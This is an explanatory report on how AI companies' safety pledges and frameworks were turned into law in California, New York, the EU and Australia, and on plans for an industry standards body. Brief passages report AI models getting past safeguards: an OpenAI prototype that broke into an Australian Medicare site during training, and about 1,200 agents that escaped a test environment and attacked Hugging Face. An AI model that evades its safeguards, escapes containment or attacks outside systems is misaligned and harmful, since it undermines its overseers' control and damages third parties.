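# How an International Framework for Frontier AI Could Start with Companies and Be Adopted by Governments

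## What it takes for governments to adopt a framework written by AI companies

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Since 2023 these companies have written safety rules for themselves, individually and jointly, and several of them now want governments to adopt common rules internationally. Companies can agree on a text in months, but they cannot impose it on a rival that refuses to sign or a start-up that does not exist yet. Only governments can do that, each within its own jurisdiction. How, then, can a text written by some companies come to bind others that never agreed to it, in more than one country?

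Frontier AI has no fixed legal meaning. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by ETO AGORA), a set of safety promises that developers signed in May 2024, defines it as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. The models this definition covers change as the technology advances. That does little harm in a promise, because no court has to apply it, but a company that might face a fine needs to know beforehand whether the rule covers its model. Laws and proposals have defined the term in different ways.

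### Why developers ask for common rules

A developer that tests a model for three extra months, or decides not to train one at all, bears the whole cost itself, including sales lost to rivals. Everyone, including those rivals, shares the gain in safety, which may be small if the rivals carry on as before.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. A safety framework is a company policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. A later version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*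 (2026), gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry, and it has added some promises that take effect only if competitors do the same.

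Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real and conclude that a company that believes this ought to campaign for regulation harder than Anthropic had done by March 2026. They also report an argument against promises that a company makes alone. If crossing a capability threshold (a defined level of ability at which extra duties begin) triggers an expensive pause, the company has a reason not to announce that it has crossed it.

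By the summer of 2026, the worry about slowing down alone had spread well beyond one company. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, as preferring that the labs design such mechanisms voluntarily before Washington steps in. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by pressing on regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

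Whether companies need outside enforcement to keep to a joint framework may depend on how high the risk of disaster is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability outpaces safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms hold back without government involvement. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do. A joint framework could help in these intermediate cases even without enforcement, because each firm would have a clearer idea of what to expect from the other. Where the risk is low, a promise alone will probably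 fail, and the firms need an outside penalty.

In the model, firms care only about their own lost profits, so they give little weight to a danger that falls mainly on the public. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. In a framework, rules about disclosing capabilities still inside the lab therefore matter as much as rules about release.

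*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some behavioural evidence, on a much smaller scale. Participants chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in a game don't face the same pressures as companies with shareholders and lawyers, but the result suggests that the developer in second or third place will be the most likely to break a common rule.

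Safety may not be the companies' only motive. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could primarily protect incumbent firms and their profits. A framework written by the market leaders invites that suspicion even if its rules are good.

### The kinds of text and their legal force

Rules for frontier AI come in seven forms, here in rough order of legal force.

| Text | Who issues it | What it obliges | Who can enforce it |
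|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | One developer | That developer, until it changes the policy | The developer itself, under public criticism |
| Joint pledge | Several developers, sometimes with a government | The signatories, as a matter of honour | Other signatories, customers and the press |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nobody, until a contract or a law requires it | Customers and certifiers; regulators if a law requires it |
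| Code of practice | Usually a regulator, with industry and other experts | Those who sign it; it spells out duties in a statute | The regulator, through the statute behind the code |
| Political declaration | Governments | Governments, politically | Other governments, by pressure |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone the law covers | Regulators and courts |
| Treaty | States | The states that consent to it | Other parties, by the treaty's own procedures; national authorities against companies |

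The order is only rough. A code backed by statute can constrain a company more than a declaration by dozens of governments, and a treaty with vague duties can have less effect than a precise national law.

A company can write a policy quickly and change it just as quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several systems of AI governance and finds that the frontier labs' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. The labs define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria, report on themselves and revise the terms alone. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

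In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise, but no one is added to enforce it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), such arrangements depend on reputation, contracts and pressure between the parties. A government's signature does not change this by itself. President Trump signed the White House accord of September 2026 alongside six companies and described it as morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

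Technical standards are more detailed but also voluntary at first. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) classes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, as a non-enforceable text, and argues that there are now so many such texts that they overlap and compete. Codes of practice are more closely tied to the law. The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties and relies on standards and codes to specify them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act relies on both more than earlier frameworks did and gives industry a substantial role in shaping them. Companies can thus help write the details of a binding law without voting on the law itself.

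Political declarations attract many endorsements, partly because they require so little. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

A text's wording and title do not reliably show whether it is legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 94 requirements phrased with "must", most of them outside hard law; half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding AI instrument of their own. Conversely, the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a "declaration" can be a treaty if the parties intended to bind themselves, as Britain and China did in their 1984 declaration on Hong Kong.

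The same guide gives four tests for a treaty. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the text, and the text must be in writing. Companies fail the second test, so they cannot be parties to a treaty, although they can draft treaty language, lobby for it and attend negotiations as observers.

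### Four routes to public force

The quickest route is endorsement, in which a government declares its support for the companies' framework without accepting any legal duty. Endorsement can give the framework standing beyond the companies that wrote it and make it easier for other governments to adopt, but every company remains as free to abandon it as before.

A government can go further and write the text into its own rules. Sometimes legislators codify an existing practice by putting it into statutory language. Williams and Freund say that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and eleven other companies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In other cases the law refers to an outside document, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. This saves the legislature from writing technical detail, but a law that names a fixed edition becomes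 outdated when that edition does, and one that accepts whatever edition is current lets private drafters change legal duties without a vote. More narrowly, a government can use procurement rules to make compliance a condition of selling to it. Such a rule often needs no new statute, but it does not bind a developer that does not want the contract.

Delegation means that the state gives authority to a private body and, in most designs, supervises it. In the US, for example, a self-regulatory organisation called FINRA writes and enforces rules for its member brokerage firms, and the federal securities regulator oversees FINRA. Delegation is attractive for AI because some safety claims mean little until a trusted third party has certified them, and *Beyond Training* argues that pure self-regulation does not fill that role. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all proposed a single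 standards body in 2026, though they disagreed about how much power the federal government should hold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

The last of the four routes is a treaty, which is usually the slowest and is the only one that binds states to one another. A government that only endorses a text or passes its own statute can later reverse that decision without breaking a legal promise to another country.

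A text can take these routes in sequence, beginning with an endorsement and later becoming part of a statute. The signatories of the White House accord wrote that it might make sense to codify their steps later.

### Signature, ratification and accession

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a government to its terms. Where a treaty requires ratification, according to the UN guide, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process and obliges it in good faith not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to the treaty's terms later, when it ratifies, which gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state can join a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed by acceding to it, which has the same legal effect as ratifying. The IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms* adds that a state can accede only if the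 treaty provides for accession or all the parties agree to it afterwards.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how much time can pass between these steps. The Council adopted the text in May 2024, and the first governments signed it on 5 September. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed only one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not one of the Council's 46 member states, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The United States signed on the first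 day but has not ratified, so it is bound only by the good-faith duty.

Even if fully ratified, the convention would reach companies only through its parties, which have some choice in how they deal with private actors. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them through the AI Act. Norway has promised to apply the same principles without naming a law, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". A developer working in all three places could therefore face different duties in each.

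### Questions for every case

Companies and governments have tried versions of all these routes, in AI and in older industries. The first thing to compare is who drafted the text, because drafters know which rules would be costly for them and tend to avoid writing those. The second is the order in which parties signed, because the French or Chinese government may view a text backed only by American companies differently from one that other governments signed at the outset.

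States can choose whether to join, so examining each attempt also means identifying what they gained by joining, whether safer technology, money, access to a product, or perhaps just a say in decisions. Someone must also have checked compliance, because otherwise the firms would again have had to trust one another about capabilities they could hide. It matters who stayed out, because a single capable developer outside the rules can revive the pressure that led the others to ask for them.

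## From the Seoul pledges of 2024 to law in Europe, the United States and Australia

The published safety framework has come closer to being a general legal duty than any other safety practice that AI companies devised for themselves. In 2023 a company could choose whether to write one. By December 2026 California required large developers to publish one, New York was about to do the same, EU regulators expected one from the makers of the most capable models, and the Australian government had announced that it would demand one. Legislators left out some of what the companies had promised and added duties that the companies had never offered.

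### From company policy to the Seoul pledge

The idea behind Anthropic's 2023 framework came from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares developers' policies, including their capability thresholds. Anthropic set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI adopted its first policy later in 2023 and now has two levels. Models with "High" abilities need safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" abilities need them during development.

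Governments took an interest almost at once. Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea, the hosts of the next summit, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined later.

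The text contains eight promises grouped under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies manage risk effectively. They promise to assess their models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and describe what they will do if a model crosses one. The second outcome is accountability, which here means assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company. The third is transparency. Companies promise to report publicly on all of this, though they may withhold sensitive commercial information, and to share more detail with their home governments.

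The strongest promise comes under the first outcome, where a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risks below its thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and the text names nobody to check compliance.

Some supporters saw the pledge as a first step towards regulation. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to the developer xAI, said that the pledge helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

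### How well the companies kept their promises

The companies had already made similar promises in Washington. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, label AI-generated content and report on safety. They said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

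Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

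The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months earlier. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of that gap is probably because the commitments fit some signatories poorly. For example, a company that mostly builds products on other firms' models has few models of its own to protect.

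Companies scored best where a promise suited their business. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. They scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and no full marks on three indicators.) Some of the companies that scored zero may have had security measures they kept private, since the commitments did not require them to publish these. The scores also don't measure whether the White House changed anyone's behaviour, because companies got the same credit for things they would have done anyway.

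The central promise made at Seoul was easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing that qualified. Those six included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found.

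The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence gathered up to 3 June, covers only nine large developers, seven of them Seoul signatories. Five of the seven had published frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not, sixteen months after the deadline.

Still, the pledge probably had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. Before signing, several of those companies had given no indication that they would write one.

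A company can publish a safety framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Those standards are harsh for a practice that was two years old, but a company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore came from commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

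Many frameworks leave the company free to decide what to do when a commitment starts to conflict with its interests. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to significant steps like pausing development, and often could not tell who in the company would make the final decision. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, so four companies left out the part of the strongest Seoul promise that covers development.

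The leading companies have since retreated further. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, and some of the four now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. It is hard to say whether any of them has broken the Seoul commitments, because the text allows companies to revise their approach. That flexibility made the text easy to sign, but it also makes the text a poor guide to what a company will do under pressure.

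### What California and New York wrote into law

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a final, amended version in March 2026. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

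| | Company practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Promised at Seoul; company can revise or drop it | Large developers must write, publish and obey one | Large developers must publish and implement one, and review it every year |
| Danger thresholds | Set by each company | Set by each company, which must describe them | Company must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk |
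| Serious incidents | General promise to work towards sharing information | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Varies by company | Legal protections | No equivalent in the published summaries |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million at first, then up to $3 million |
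| In force | From 2023, company by company | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The upper rows of the table come almost directly from company practice. SB 53 obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and the required subjects resemble the headings of the company policies that METR had compared. Because the law requires compliance, a company that ignores its own policy now risks a fine as well as the criticism it risked before.

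But the company still writes the policy. SB 53 requires it to describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but doesn't define how much risk is too much. In California, the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an unacceptably dangerous model binds a company only if the company has put it in its own framework, in terms firm enough for a court to apply. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and it is difficult to see how a developer could violate a statement that it "may consider" a pause. A strict framework now carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives lawyers a reason to soften the wording.

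The duty to report incidents was the larger addition. Before these laws, a developer could decide whether to tell any authority that something had gone badly wrong, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. But both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a loss of control or a breach of a model's weights leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model hacked a website and hurt nobody, its developer would have to report it only if the incident fit that last category.

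New York's RAISE Act moved closer to company practice after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version defined large developers by their spending on computing and required them to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold and lowered the penalties. She wanted a unified benchmark among the leading technology states, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and created an office within its financial regulator to run the law. It dropped the audit requirement, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois will require audits under a similar law, SB 315, from the start of 2027.

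The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters, so a French or Chinese company that wants customers there falls under it if its model is large enough. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a start-up that trains such a model on little revenue need not publish a framework, but must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model. These state laws solve part of the problem that defeats pledges, because they bind companies that never signed one.

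### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried to stop this patchwork from growing. The first serious attempt ended in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order set up a Justice Department task force to bring those challenges and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with onerous rules. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that the order does not override state law as an act of Congress could. The administration therefore needs to win in court.

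Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. By November 2026, SB 53 was in force. New York had opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce AI law. The federal campaign may have made states more cautious about going further than other states, but it had not stopped either law.

### The European Union's reverse order

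The EU began with a law, the AI Act. Its member states gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies announced their pledges in Seoul. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act leaves the practical details to a code of practice.

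Independent experts chaired the working groups that drafted the Code. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, commented on successive drafts. The final text appeared in July 2025, and the European Commission and the member states approved it on 1 August, one day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies strongly influenced the Code, but they did not control the drafting, and the statute had already set what the Code would cover.

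The Code draws on much the same company practice as California's law, although the legal steps came in the reverse order. Its safety and security chapter requires a framework, thresholds and safeguards, all of which appear in the Seoul text, and goes further on several of them. Companies must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. This preserves the Seoul promise that California left to each company. Companies must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

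A company that signs the Code gets an agreed way to show that it complies with the Act. European technical standards will eventually serve the same purpose, but the Future of Life Institute does not expect them before August 2027. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods meet them. The Commission said signatories could expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. This is a better incentive than any offered in Seoul, because it makes it easier to meet a duty that the company cannot avoid.

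Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most for frontier risk, and objected to the copyright rules as overreach. Mistral has signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code but has published no framework. The Code requires companies to give their framework to the Commission's AI Office, so the regulator may hold one from Mistral that the public has never seen.

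For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million.

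The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th or the 29th depending on the published account. One set asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code, which is still officially voluntary, or to comply with its three chapters in some other way.

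Whether the Commission will use its strongest powers against an American company depends on politics as much as on law. Shortly before enforcement began, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms after Brussels announced a fine against Google under a different law. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

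### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and broke into an Australian government website that hosts Medicare statistics. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The delay angered ministers, although the direct damage was small and the information was not sensitive personal data.

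OpenAI had signed the White House commitments and the Seoul text and had published a framework, but none of these gave Australia a right to prompt notice. The American state laws would not have helped much either. They require reports to state authorities or, in an emergency, to another authority with jurisdiction, and a break-in that injured no one might not have met the definition of an incident.

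On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate. To operate in the country, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, and allow independent evaluation of their models. They would also have to quickly report incidents to the government, publish safety and security frameworks, and keep up with revised standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the existing AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise.

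This list also includes the published framework, but the sections on outside testing and notification address what went wrong in June. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that one is to consider a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. The companies' own policies contain nothing similar.

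The government has not yet published a draft bill, a starting date or a threshold for deciding which models the law would cover. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also points out that the announcement does not limit how the authorities could use the information in an incident report. Those limits are worth settling early, because a company that fears prosecution over its own report will consult its lawyers before reporting an incident.

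### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

Hendrycks's 2024 prediction has held up fairly well. Sixteen months after Seoul, California made safety frameworks a legal requirement, and New York and Illinois followed. The pledge helped because, by the time California legislators were drafting SB 53, a dozen companies had already written such a framework and could not easily call the requirement unworkable. Legislators could also use an existing vocabulary of thresholds, evaluations and safeguards.

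The rival view is that pledges give governments an excuse to wait, and Britain's record offers some support for it. In May 2024, the trade publication Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, citing Politico, reports that three of four major developers had not yet given the British safety institute the early access to models that they had agreed to at Bletchley. In the United States, Congress had still not turned the 2023 White House commitments into law more than three years later.

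Industry figures have also worked against regulation directly. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI was among the backers who gave more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation. OpenAI had by then signed every major safety pledge. But the fund is evidence that lobbying delays laws, not that pledges do. Showing that a pledge caused the delay would require a legislature that was ready to act but held back because of companies' promises. Neither the British reply nor the congressional record quite establishes that.

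The evidence suggests that pledges influence the content of laws more than their timing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to liability for catastrophic harm and required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. The bill he signed a year later was much less strict and stayed close to what companies already did. New York then amended its own bill to match California's. Company practice made these laws easier to pass, and it may also have limited how far they went.

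The timing of legislation seems to depend on things other than the Seoul pledges. The EU settled the main terms of its law before Seoul, and Australia acted after a break-in, although both have drawn on the practice that the pledges spread.

Law appears to improve the practice of publishing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, including Meta, which had refused to sign the European Code. Over roughly the same period, four of the five weakened their promises to pause, which were their most demanding commitments and which American law did not require them to keep.

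The White House accord of September 2026 does not go much further than what the companies had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. If Congress one day codifies the accord as written, the resulting federal law could be weaker than New York's. Anyone hoping to turn a company text into law might therefore pay most attention to what it leaves out.

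## The labs' plan for a standards body of their own

The pledges of 2023 and 2024 had no organisation to administer them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a version of it without the government, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

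The labs had a commercial reason to want a standing procedure. TechCentral reports that in June the US commerce secretary put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off worldwide, then spent about two and a half weeks negotiating their return without published rules. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

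### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis suggests that the United States set up a standards body along the lines of FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing. The body would write the tests and, where national security is at stake, run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

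A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above set thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. The American and European laws instead use the amount of computing that went into training. A developer can calculate that in advance, but the measure may miss an efficient model trained with less computing. Benchmarks avoid that problem, but someone has to run them on a model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

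At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release, so a company that allowed only a week would still be taking part. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model would have to pass them before release in the US market, including foreign and open-weight models. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or which law would make them compulsory. A private body cannot ban a product from sale, so Congress, or an agency that already has suitable powers, would have to impose the requirement. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if one seemed necessary, but Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that either.

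Hassabis's essay says that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. It does not promise an independent majority, though many reports suggest it does. That detail comes from his interview with Axios, where he also said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. If independent experts were a minority, industry members could outvote them on the questions where independence matters.

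The plan won quick support. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box among those who endorsed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had stayed out of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, called it a good starting point for discussions.

### Amodei's federal agency

A month earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something stricter. Anthropic had previously campaigned for transparency laws such as California's, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Any model above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block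 or reverse a model's release, but only if one of these four risks was unacceptable, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism.

The two plans are closer than the comparison of FINRA with the FAA implies. Amodei would accept private testers if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis wants federal oversight of his private body. They differ mainly on who can block a release, and when. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency to have that power from the start, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary review. Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

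David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to any such agency. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China continued without the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). The complaint about queues applies less to Hassabis's plan, at least until its tests become compulsory.

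In July, an incident at OpenAI exposed a gap in both plans. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Testing the model before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. On 30 November, Amodei published a second set of proposals that addresses this gap. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the proposals would require developers to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would allow the government to block either step. They would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable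 successors.

### How FINRA's rules become binding

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA licenses people who work in the securities business, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. Its authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and later amendments, which give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) several forms of control over it.

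A firm that wants to buy and sell securities for the American public must register with the SEC and, with few exceptions, join FINRA. A firm that resigned to avoid FINRA's rules would have to give up most of its business. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. FINRA's staff inspect member firms. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and expulsion usually ends its business with the public. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA itself and can change its rules.

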